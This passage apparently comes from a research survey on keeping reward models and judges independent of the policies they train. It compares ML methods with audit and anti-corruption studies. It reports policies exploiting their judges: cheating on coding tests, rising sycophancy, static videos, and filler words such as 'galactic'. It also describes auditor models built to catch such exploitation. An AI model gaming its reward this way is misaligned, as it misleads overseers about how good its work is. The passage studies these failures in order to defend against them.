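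τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (N(N − 1)/2).

Three answers form three pairs, so a ranking that orders two pairs correctly and one incorrectly scores (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Scores range from −1 for a completely reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

As with a reward model fitted by the Bradley–Terry formula, nothing here pushes all scores up together. The training algorithm compares each answer only with its group's average, and τ depends only on the order.

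The combined model, trained from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B, scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following graded by GPT-4o. A policy trained against a separate, frozen judge scored 42.2. On RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two answers, Lu and colleagues report 85.15 for their combined model and 83.55 for the separate judge.

The score of 85.15 comes from a version trained without open-ended requests, which therefore never graded its own answers, so it is weaker evidence for self-grading than it looks. The published judging scores do not include the mixture that did best on AlpacaEval. A version trained on rankings and self-graded requests, without the mathematics and coding, reached 84.70, so self-grading did no obvious damage while the recorded rankings remained in the training data. Without those rankings, the score was 62.39, not far above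 the untrained model's 57.22.

Chen and Pan's image generator had no outside labels to keep its judging accurate. Its contrast with the text system suggests that a steady supply of such labels can offset much of the harm from shared parameters, but the comparison is loose because one system made images and the other wrote text. RewardBench, like Yuan and colleagues' test, also has the weakness of leaving out the model's own latest answers.

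### Judges rewarded for finding faults

Other developers set the judge against the policy. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a policy alongside a critic whose job is to find the policy's mistakes. For a biography, one turn goes like this:

1. The policy writes the biography.
2. The critic picks out one claim that it predicts is false, such as a date of birth.
3. An outside validator checks the claim against Wikipedia.
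4. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. If it is true, the policy earns 1 and the critic 0.

In symbols, training looks for

max over policies, min over critics, of E[R(s, a, c)],

where s is the request, a is the policy's output, c is the point the critic chose to check, and R is 1 if the output passes that check. A policy that does well against the best possible critic makes no mistakes that the validator could confirm. The critic gains nothing from a false accusation. The validator therefore does the same job as the assumption in the three-tier model that an agency cannot forge proof.

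The share of correct claims in eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model first dipped from 65.3% to 64.1%, because the untrained critic often chose claims that were true or mistakes that hardly mattered. It then rose to 88.9%. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks instead of 77,000.

Wu and colleagues then changed parts of the system, using a 4-billion-parameter model:

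| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator replaced by random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Critic frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained against the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

When the verdicts were random, the policy ended up slightly worse than if it had never trained, even though the critic still opposed it, so an opposing critic is of no use without something to establish which of them is right.

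Training against the frozen critic produced the highest share of correct claims, partly because the policy learned to make fewer claims. When trained against the updated critic, the policy made more correct claims than before training and far fewer wrong ones. On programming problems, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39%. The resulting policies performed similarly, solving 92.1% and 93.3% of the 164 HumanEval problems, a difference of about two problems.

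Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, put the contest before the main training run. They start with a frozen reward model and train two further models around it. The Hacker looks for answers that the reward model overrates. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates A, the probability that a high-scoring answer is genuinely good. With r for the reward model's score, the Hacker's reward is

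r + λ log A,

less a KL penalty. With λ = 0.5, an answer that the Auditor rates at 0.9 costs the Hacker about 0.05, and one rated at 0.2 costs it about 0.8. The Hacker therefore does best with answers that deceive both models. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's latest tricks, together with a stock of older ones that it had missed.

The Auditor then stays frozen while the real policy trains on the reward r × A^γ. With γ = 2, an answer with the Auditor's average rating for genuine answers (0.89) keeps 79% of its reward, while one with its average rating for exploits (0.21) keeps about 4%. The policy cannot influence the Auditor, which learned from a different, more aggressive opponent.

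In the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the Auditor it rose only to 36.4%, and helpfulness was almost the same as under ordinary training. The policy cheated on programming tests at a rate of 56.9% without the Auditor and 18.4% with it. Beigi and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers without the Auditor. This helped less, with 43.1% sycophancy and 32.3% cheating.

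A judge trained against one opponent may not work well against another. Auditors trained only on sycophancy or only on padded answers were barely better than chance at detecting cheating on programming tests. The Auditor also stays frozen while the policy trains, so, like any frozen judge, it can become less reliable as the policy changes. Beigi and colleagues argue that an Auditor trained against a strong Hacker can withstand the milder pressure of normal training. Their runs are consistent with this, but they don't test much longer runs.

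### Provers and verifiers

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proposes a game in which a verifier with limited computing power tries to find the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. A more powerful prover tries to persuade it of a particular answer, whether or not that answer is true. The verifier should rely on the prover's messages only as far as it can check them, and training is meant to produce arguments that a weak judge can check.

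The paper analyses several versions of the game with different rules and finds that only some have good equilibria, meaning stable outcomes in which the verifier reaches the right answer. These include versions in which the verifier commits to a way of judging before the prover responds. Committing first protects the verifier only if its way of judging is good, because the prover can tailor its response to it.

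*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applied the idea to language models and found that verifiers trained this way also resisted kinds of attack they had not been trained on. The policy, however, can lose accuracy when it trains to be checkable as well as correct, a loss that Kim and Lee (2026) discuss as the "legibility tax" in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They propose training one model, the solver, only to be correct. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's solutions in a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answers.

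A judge can also be trained against a policy that shares its parameters. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes an earlier system, RARO, in which one shared model served as both policy and critic. The method descends from generative adversarial networks, in which a discriminator learns to tell a model's outputs from real examples while the model learns to fool it. RARO performed well without a program to check its answers. In these methods, the real examples serve as the outside anchor, so the critic can learn which answers came from people even when nobody has marked any answer right or wrong. It may then penalise a correct answer because no person would have written it that way.

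### Training two models in turn

A judge can also train jointly with a partner other than the policy. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained one model to write a rubric (a list of criteria for a given request) and another to compare two answers using that rubric. Both receive a reward of 1 when the final choice matches a recorded preference and 0 otherwise. They have the same goal, like the colluding agents in the peer-verification game, but they get no reward for agreeing with each other unless the choice also matches the recorded preference.

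The judge and the rubric writer train alternately, with the rubrics fixed while the judge trains and the judge fixed while the rubric writer trains. If the judge has a probability p of choosing correctly under a fixed rubric, the noise in its training signal is proportional to p(1 − p). When the rubrics also change, the differences between them add more noise, so Xu and colleagues train the judge first.

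This order averaged 74.8 across ten tests of judging, compared with 72.4 when the rubric writer went first. Most of the difference came from one test of following precise instructions, where the scores were 41.9 and 24.4, and the reverse order did better on several others. The results are reasonable evidence for alternating with care, but weak evidence for a general rule about which should go first.

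The policy is not involved in any of this. It trains afterwards on the finished judge's choices, and its average score on three benchmarks rose through three rounds. The design satisfies all three parts of the condition, but it means the judge never learns from the policy's new outputs.

### Accurate or merely severe

A judge rewarded for opposing the policy might just learn to reject more. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated checking, gives a simple way to see what that would cost. If the judge gives a reward of 1 for acceptance, a correct answer earns 1 − (false-negative rate) on average and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate. The difference between them is what the policy can learn from:

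J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

Severity is no better than leniency when measured by J. A lenient judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has J = 0.6, and so does a severe judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones. A judge that accepts everything and one that rejects everything both have J = 0, so the policy learns nothing from either.

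However, the formula treats errors as random, and a policy can only learn to exploit systematic ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this by training the same policy against a series of deliberately damaged verifiers and measuring its true score with an exact one. Policies exploited a verifier when it overrated something they could do. When one damaged verifier rated outputs more than 0.3 too low, the policy's true score still rose from 0.731 to between 0.840 and 0.875, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 when it trained against the exact verifier. At least in this setting, underrating everything did much less harm than overrating something the policy could do.

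A judge can be too severe. When Beigi and colleagues raised γ beyond 2 or 3, the Auditor kept reducing exploitation but also began to suppress good answers. Pushing the Hacker harder to evade detection cut sycophancy by a further 1.5 points, but it also cut helpfulness by 4.7. A fault-finding judge also gives limited guidance, because its rejections show the policy what to avoid but not what to do instead. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents a method that learns from rejections alone, because with many incomplete checkers a rejection is good evidence of failure, while an acceptance means only that the checker found nothing wrong. The method still improves performance with several types of checker.

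Whether opposition makes a judge accurate therefore depends on what happens when it accuses wrongly. The critic in RLAC loses its reward if the validator finds no fault. In Gujarat, auditors earned a bonus for matching the colleges' readings and nothing extra for catching violations, and they were still slightly too lenient on balance. The Auditor of Beigi and colleagues is accurate largely because they chose its training examples carefully. When they chose the examples of exploitation at random, its chance of rating a genuine answer above an exploit fell from 82% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

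## Checks against evidence from outside the loop

The second condition for an independent judge is that some of its updates are based on evidence that neither the judge nor the policy produced. A judge with its own parameters and nothing to gain from approval can still fail this condition if it learns only from its own verdicts.

Engineering colleges in Gujarat supplied outside evidence by repeating a fifth of the auditors' measurements, but that reform came with three others. Two studies of corruption provide more evidence on the effect of audits alone and on how audits interact with pay.

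### Audits of roads and hospitals

Benjamin Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but a randomly chosen group learned before construction that auditors would certainly come. Afterwards, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material was in them, and surveyors collected local prices. Olken compared each road's estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. More than a quarter of the money was missing in villages without the extra audits, and guaranteed audits reduced that share by about 8 percentage points.

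Olken also tested monitoring by villagers, inviting them to the meetings where project leaders accounted for the money. This had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages, which workers could check against their own pay, but not missing materials, which are much harder for residents to measure, so the extra people watching had no better evidence about them than before.

The audits did not prevent most of the losses, since a guaranteed audit may still fail to find the theft or lead to punishment. Project leaders in audited villages also gave more of the jobs to relatives, so some of the corruption may have moved to where auditors weren't looking. If an outside check covers only some kinds of error, a policy's errors can similarly shift during training to the kinds it doesn't cover.

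Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, examined what public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies. In 1996 the city began to collect and compare these prices. They fell by about 15% in nine months, then rose again but stayed about 10% below their old level. Compared with the period before the crackdown, purchasing officials' pay made no difference to prices while scrutiny was at its height. Once scrutiny had eased to a moderate level, hospitals with better-paid officials paid lower prices.

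This fits a simple calculation. Suppose an official can steal B. With probability p, the official is caught and loses a job worth W more than the next best one. Stealing doesn't pay if p × W is greater than B. With B = 100 and W = 500, p must exceed 20%. No salary is high enough if nobody checks, because p is then zero. When detection is nearly certain, even a modest salary is enough, and raising it deters no more theft. Good pay therefore matters most when audits are possible but not certain.

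In the same way, a training objective that rewards a judge for accuracy has no effect on outputs whose correctness nobody can establish.

### How far a few outside labels go

An invented example shows how the share of outside labels might matter. Let L be the judge's added leniency, meaning the rise in its false-positive rate since training began. Each round of updating on the judge's own verdicts adds d. A share w of the labels comes from outside and pulls the judge back toward its original standard, so that

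next L = (1 − w)(L + d).

Leniency stops changing when L = (1 − w)d/w. The table uses d = 0.02, or 2 percentage points per round.

| Share of outside labels, w | Added leniency after 10 rounds | Level at which it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Never settles |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With no outside labels, the false-positive rate climbs until the judge accepts everything. If a tenth of the labels come from outside, the rate stops climbing, but only after the judge has become much more lenient. Halving d would halve every figure in the table, so a developer can also address the causes of the drift.

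The example assumes that the outside labels are correct. If they are too lenient by b, the judge settles b higher, and collecting more labels of the same kind will never remove that excess. The example also assumes that the labels cover the outputs on which the judge is drifting. If the policy finds a kind of error that no outside label covers, w is zero for that kind of error, whatever the overall share.

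### Updated judges and the source of their labels

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared frozen and updated judges on mathematics problems. The judge, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored each of the policy's responses between 0 and 1, given the question and a reference answer. With a frozen judge, the policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test collapsed around step 120 of training, while the judge's average score jumped to nearly 1. The policy's final accuracy was 29.7%, down from 54.6% at the start. With a judge updated at every step, the average score stayed near 0.5 and the policy's accuracy reached 58.05%.

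The labels for these updates came from Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the reference. At each step, the team took a response the program had accepted and used a language model to rewrite it so that it reached a wrong answer. They used the program to confirm that the new answer was wrong, then trained the judge to score the original above the rewrite. The judge's accuracy on a fixed test stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7% throughout.

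Nearly all of Math-Verify's many mistakes are rejections of right answers. On 1,098 test responses, it accepted only 2.7% of the wrong ones but rejected 37% of the right ones, because it often fails to find an answer written in an unusual format. On the fixed test of judging, it was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the judge before any updates. Yet when Hong and colleagues used Math-Verify alone as the reward, the policy reached 57.55% on MATH500, almost twice the result with the more accurate frozen judge, probably because a policy gains nothing when a judge rejects a right answer.

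The updated judge therefore beat the program that supplied its labels by only half a point. Developers may get most of the benefit by using a program directly where it can check the answers. Updating a judge is easier to justify if the judge can apply what it learned from the program's labels to answers that the program can't read.

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled real videos as the outside evidence for a video generator. The reward comes from a small scoring head attached to the generator itself, which takes the generator's compressed, still-noisy version of a video as input. When the head was frozen, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while a standard measure of motion fell from 68 to 28 because the generator had learned to make nearly static clips.

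CoRe refits the scoring head five to ten times for every update to the generator. Each refit uses a new generated video and two real ones for the same prompt, one labelled good and the other poor. The head learns to rank the good real video above the other two. Without the poor real video, it could succeed just by spotting signs that a video was generated, which may have little to do with quality. The generator's average score across six measures rose from 81.4 to 84.1. Most of the gain came from more movement, and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4.

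Updating the judge was not enough by itself. In other runs, Su and colleagues kept updating the head but changed the generator's objective. In CoRe, a generated video earns no extra reward once it scores as well as the matching real one, and another term keeps its features close to those of real videos. The altered runs used a fixed target score and dropped the feature term. In one, movement reached 90 at step 300 and fell to 19 by step 750. That run still had a better average than the untrained generator at step 400, so the CoRe result, taken at step 600, is only modest evidence of long-term stability.

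The most systematic study of repeated updates is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025). They ran four rounds of RLHF, each with new comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. A larger reward model stood in for human labellers, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and up to 160 million in the reward models.

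Exploitation shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some exploitation remained after the fourth with every method the team tried. They got much better results by training each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far, instead of only the latest. Restarting each policy from the original model was also safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, because a policy that had learned to exploit an early reward model often failed to recover.

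Every label in this study came from outside the loop, so by the reasoning in the invented example above, the reward models should not have become more lenient. A different problem remained because each new reward model was frozen while the policy trained against it, which gave the policy time to find that model's particular errors. Outside labels can therefore keep a reward model's standards from slipping and still leave it unsafe to optimise against.

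### Outside scores for one image in sixteen

Chen and Pan found that a self-grading image generator damages its own judge when the two share weights, and that it exploits the judge even when the judge is frozen. To limit the damage, they let the judge's weights follow the generator's for the first 250 steps, so that the judge isn't out of date from the start, and then freeze them. To counter the exploitation, they then have a panel of three outside models score a small share of the images in the judge's place.

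The lock removed 89% of the extra damage from sharing weights. The panel's rating of the images still fell by more than three times the allowed amount, because the generator continued to exploit the locked judge. The outside scores were needed to address this exploitation. A stronger KL penalty could not replace them, because any setting strong enough to prevent the decline also stopped the generator from learning.

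| What scored the images | GenEval (49.5 before training) | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Locked judge only | 44.9 | 2.51 |
| Locked judge, with the panel scoring 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 2.64 |
| Panel, every image | 51.5 | 7.43 |
| A separate 7-billion-parameter judge, every image | 56.0 | 10.38 |
| Full method, with the panel scoring 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 2.91 |

Scoring one image in 16 made each step about 5% slower and turned a loss of 4.6 points on GenEval into a gain of 4.9. Scoring more images reduced the gain, which was only 2 points when the panel scored every image. In that run, the panel's rating rose more than ten times as much as it did with occasional scoring. Either the generator had begun to exploit the panel, or it was learning to produce qualities that the panel rates highly and GenEval doesn't measure, such as an attractive style. An outside judge that supplies the whole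 reward is under the same optimization pressure as any other frozen judge.

The full method has the locked judge score each image at several levels of added noise, which makes it harder for the generator to earn a high score through some fine detail. It also adds a way to choose which images go to the panel. An unlocked copy of the judge continues to change with the generator, and the method compares its scores with the locked judge's to find the images that the unlocked copy has come to overrate. When the differences grow, the method sends the three most overrated images in a group of 12 to the panel, and also uses the panel's scores to correct those of the other images in the group.

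Choosing and correcting images this way added 1.7 GenEval points over a fixed schedule. The full method raised Show-o2's GenEval score from 73.0 to 79.2, although the locked judge alone had lowered it. The panel is outside the loop, but it is made of learned models, so its scores are not ground truth. The GenEval gains are better evidence that the images improved, because GenEval was not used as a reward.

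### Proofs, prose and medical advice

Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a self-critic that starts from existing preference data. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep updating the critic with the policy's latest answers to problems that a program can check, so that its standards keep pace with the policy. The critic then applies what it has learned to tasks that no program can check. How well this works must depend on how similar the two kinds of task are. Practice at spotting false answers in mathematics may help a critic notice a factual error in an essay, but it is less likely to help it notice that an essay is dull.

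*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) deals with mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. The researchers had mathematicians score a sample of model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier to list each proof's flaws and predict its score, with a reward of 1 minus the distance between the predicted score and the expert's.

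That reward gave a verifier full marks for scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if the flaws it listed did not exist. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's written analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

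Once the verifier was training a proof-writing policy, new proofs arrived with subtler errors, and expert labels took longer to produce. Shao and colleagues turned to labelling by repetition:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw, also several times, and a majority decides whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
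4. If no reported flaw holds up, the proof counts as correct.
5. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

Repeated analyses can find flaws that a single one misses. If one analysis finds a certain flaw 10% of the time, 32 independent analyses will find it at least once about 97% of the time. The verifier can then learn to catch in one attempt what used to take many. But if it never notices a certain kind of flaw, 32 attempts won't help, and step 4 labels the proof correct. The remaining errors therefore tend to be flawed proofs labeled correct, so it is important to keep comparing the verifier with experts even after their labels are no longer used for training.

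Mathematicians also provided an outside check on the final results by grading the policy's best proofs. They found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Earlier in the same project, when the proof writer had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. This supports keeping a separate verifier.

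In medicine, the outside evidence can come from the material used to build the judge. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Baichuan M2, a medical model trained with a simulated patient and automatically written scoring criteria. The criteria change with the conversation, but the survey still treats the reward as grounded in human judgment because medical records, real conversations and clinical standards determine what the evaluator learns to reward.

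### Retraining on known exploits

New training data don't always carry new evidence. In the counselling experiment of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the team assembled about 15,000 pairs of replies to teach the reward model about exploits that a policy had already found. In each pair, one reply showed a listed exploit, such as stacking several questions together, and the other showed none. The team added these pairs to the reward model's original 30,000, retrained the model, and trained a new policy against it.

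The new policy behaved much like the old one. Its score from the reward model kept rising, while its rating on MindEval, a separate test of mental-health conversations, rose and then fell. Most of the exploits it found were new. Retraining had barely changed the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

This result is weaker evidence against updating a judge than it looks, because the update contained little outside evidence. The preferred replies had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, which put that model's other preferences back into the training data. A language model, not a psychologist, decided which replies contained an exploit. The team retrained the reward model only once and then froze it again. The experiment shows that fixing a list of known errors leaves the unknown ones in place.

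The same paper's own method, Dynalize, worked better. It leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties from its score:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply.

Every five steps, a large language model that takes no part in the training reads 32 recent replies with their scores. It looks for habits the reward model seems to encourage and adds at most one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every reply against the list. A penalty lapses when the policy no longer triggers it.

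| | Best rating during training | Rating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic" regardless of the prompt. One such reply is harmless, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time cannot detect that thousands of others begin the same way. The model that writes the penalties processes many replies together, so it can detect the repetition. However, it can only respond to habits that have already spread, and ratings still fell somewhat from their peak.

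Retraining might have worked better with fresh labels from psychologists in every round, but the paper does not test this. It does show that penalties also helped after retraining, so a developer can use both.

A repair to the reward can also break something that used to work. *Reward Engine* (2026) borrows a precaution from software testing. It tests a reward against counterexamples before using it, and accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the cases collected so far. The reward then stays frozen during use.

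Outside labels can give false reassurance if they come from the wrong tasks. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) showed that deliberate changes to a judge's written criteria could shift its verdicts on one set of tasks while its agreement with human labels on a benchmark held steady. The judge's parameters never changed, so this was not leniency drift, but a test for drift could miss a change in the same way. Some of the outside labels therefore have to come from the tasks the judge is currently scoring.

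### Can a loop improve without outside evidence?

Several recent systems are said to improve with little or no outside supervision. *EvoLM* (2026) argues that any outside source of reward limits how much a policy can improve, because people can't supervise abilities beyond their own and fixed criteria can't adapt as the policy changes. It proposes training the scoring criteria together with the policy instead.

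The point about fixed criteria is sound, but the point about people is weaker because outside evidence need not be human opinion. Running code, for example, can expose an error that no reviewer would have noticed. The ceiling is a more serious problem for tasks such as counselling, where expert opinion may be the best evidence available. EvoLM also includes a part of the judge that the policy cannot change, because the small model that applies the criteria stays frozen throughout.

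Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, ran a more informative test, because they trained versions with and without human guidance. For each medical question, a policy writes several answers and a second model, the rubric generator, writes several lists of criteria. The two are separate small add-ons to one shared base model. A large outside model, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides which answers meet which criteria. The policy earns the average score, and the rubric generator earns a reward with four equal parts:

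- how widely its criteria spread the answers' scores
- how different the criteria are from each other
- how closely they resemble criteria written by people
- how much an answer improves, according to the human-written criteria, when the policy revises it with the new ones

The version without human guidance drops the third part and uses the generator's own criteria to measure the improvement in the fourth. Nothing then requires the criteria to reflect quality. A generator could get a good reward for a criterion that checks for numbered headings, as long as some answers have them and they could easily be added to the rest.

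The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter model. The first two tests are medical and the others are general.

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 15.1 | 7.8 | 47.8 |
| Fixed human-written criteria | 15.8 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 32.5 |
| Evolving criteria, with human guidance | 20.8 | 16.4 | 7.7 | 53.9 |
| Evolving criteria, without it | 18.9 | 11.3 | 6.6 | 34.5 |

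Ding and colleagues conclude that adversarial training between the policy and the rubric generator can supply a rich enough signal without outside supervision. The gain on HealthBench supports this, but HealthBench was also the source of the training questions. On the other three tests, the unguided version did worse than the untrained model. Training with fixed human criteria lowered scores by almost as much, so a lack of outside evidence can't fully explain the decline. Narrow training on medical questions may also have contributed. Only the version that combined evolving criteria with human guidance avoided most of the decline.

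The claim to need no supervision is also too strong, because DeepSeek-V3.2 did all the scoring in every version, and neither the policy nor the rubric generator could alter that model. Each experiment ran only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

*EvoRubric* (2026) suggests that criteria from outside the loop aren't always better. It reports a HealthBench score of 45.1 when an 8-billion-parameter policy wrote the criteria as it trained, compared with 42.3 when the much larger GPT-4.1 wrote them. A model that trains alongside the policy may write criteria that better target the policy's current weaknesses. However, criteria determine what the judge looks for and don't provide evidence about whether an answer is correct.

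In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge without outside labels. The judge decides whether a response meets each rule in a list and explains its reasoning. A copy of the same model, called the checker, grades the reasoning, and that grade is the judge's only reward. The team updates the checker to match the judge after every training step. No policy trains at the same time, so the experiment concerns a judge's effect on itself.

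In the first design, both the judge and the checker answered YES or NO. Training made the model more likely to answer YES in either role, which raised its reward. Between steps 10 and 100, the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 and the share of YES verdicts from 73% to 79%, while accuracy stayed at 73%. Since accuracy did not change, this leniency drift must have led the judge to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

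The team then had the checker give a grade from 0 to 4 instead. The share of YES verdicts stayed near 70%, and accuracy rose from 72% to 79%. Changing the answer format removed most of the drift without any outside labels. In terms of the invented example, the change made d smaller and left w at zero.

The improvement eventually ended. The table follows the 9-billion-parameter judge. The team chose to stop at step 130.

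| Test | Before training | Step 130 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules, accuracy | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All rules for similar tasks, accuracy | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench, accuracy | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Summaries, correlation with human ratings | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Someone who watched only the first row would have kept training while the judge got worse at nearly everything else. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point with 100 prompts whose correct verdicts people had confirmed. On these they calculated

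V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3,

where A is the judge's accuracy and e is the checker's average error as a share of its scale. The checker's error counts double because training compares pairs of grades, and both grades in a pair can be wrong. V peaked near step 130 at 0.742, with a 95% interval from 0.685 to 0.797. That is too wide to identify the best step exactly, although repeating the choice on parts of the set always gave step 130 or 140.

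RecurSE therefore uses outside evidence too, but to decide when to stop rather than what to reward. This costs much less than labelling the training data, and it keeps the evidence independent because the judge never trains on it. But the evidence can't correct a judge that has started to go wrong. It can only show that the developer should go back to an earlier version.

The paper also reports a run with a larger, separate model as the judge. That judge did about as well as the self-checking one on the hard rules and fell below its starting point on HealthBench, but it declined much less by the end of training. Its correlation with human ratings of summaries was 0.46 at the end, versus 0.35 for the self-checking judge. The self-checking versions of two other models, with 27 billion and about 4 billion parameters, also lost little by the end, so the late decline isn't inevitable.

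Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a model can improve in a completely closed loop, where each method has only a base model and a set of questions without answers. They compared the results with training on the true answers. The closed loops consistently improved on the base model but levelled off below training on the true answers, and more computing did not close the gap. In the best case, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that criticised and revised its work over several turns nearly matched training on the true answers. A capable model may be able to correct many of its own errors, but a developer still needs some true answers to check whether it has.

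## How long a judge serves and how often it is updated

In regulation, the third condition for an independent judge limits how long one inspector deals with one firm. In training, it limits how fast the judge changes relative to the policy and how long the policy trains against any one version of the judge.

Limiting how long a judge serves and limiting how often it is updated both have drawbacks. An inspector who returns to the same factory every year knows where to look but may have grown friendly with the manager. A new inspector has no such ties but has to learn the factory from scratch. In training, a judge becomes less accurate as the policy changes if developers never update it, but constant updates can lead it to reward the policy's mistakes.

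### Inspectors who come back

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009, mostly for brands checking whether their suppliers followed rules on child labour, wages, hours and safety. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

| What was different about the audit | Change in violations reported |
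|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | −4% (6.5 to 6.2) |
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the brand | −8% (6.5 to 5.9) |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more course | +2% |
| The longest-serving auditor had five years with the company, not one | about +20% |

The last figure comes from the study's regression, in which the logarithm of the expected count rises by 0.07 for each year of service and falls by 0.004 times the square of the years. All the figures compare each factory with itself and adjust for the number of earlier audits, because factories fix problems over time (a fourth audit found 2.8 fewer violations than a first). The company chose auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors to factories that had become cleaner.

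Auditors with longer careers found more violations, but auditors who had been to the same factory before found slightly fewer. A company that moves experienced auditors between factories can keep most of the benefit of their experience and avoid the decline that comes with repeat visits. Short and colleagues recommend that clients insist on this.

The familiarity effect is small, and nobody measured conditions in the factories a second time, so the study can't show whether returning auditors forgave violations or failed to notice them. Short and colleagues suggest both could happen, since people who return to a place tend to check what they checked last time. Auditors who repeat their checks could miss violations without feeling any goodwill toward the manager, and the same explanation applies just as well to a judge that has the same blind spots in every round.

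Who paid for the audit mattered about twice as much as whether the auditor had visited before. In Gujarat, too, a rule limiting auditors to three consecutive years at a plant did not prevent false reports while the plant still chose and paid the auditor.

### Rotation in the laboratory and in accounting

Klaus Abbink tested rotation in the laboratory in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004). Some participants played firms that could offer bribes, and others played officials who could take the money and make a harmful decision in return. When Abbink paired firms with officials at random in every round, bribes were smaller and harmful decisions were rarer than when the same pairs stayed together. Neither side could enforce a bargain, and strangers have little reason to keep one.

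The main drawback of rotation is the loss of officials' knowledge of the firms, but officials in the laboratory experiment needed no such knowledge. The experiment also leaves out a firm's public reputation. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, every official serves only briefly, but the firm can still reward silence because later officials see how it treated earlier ones.

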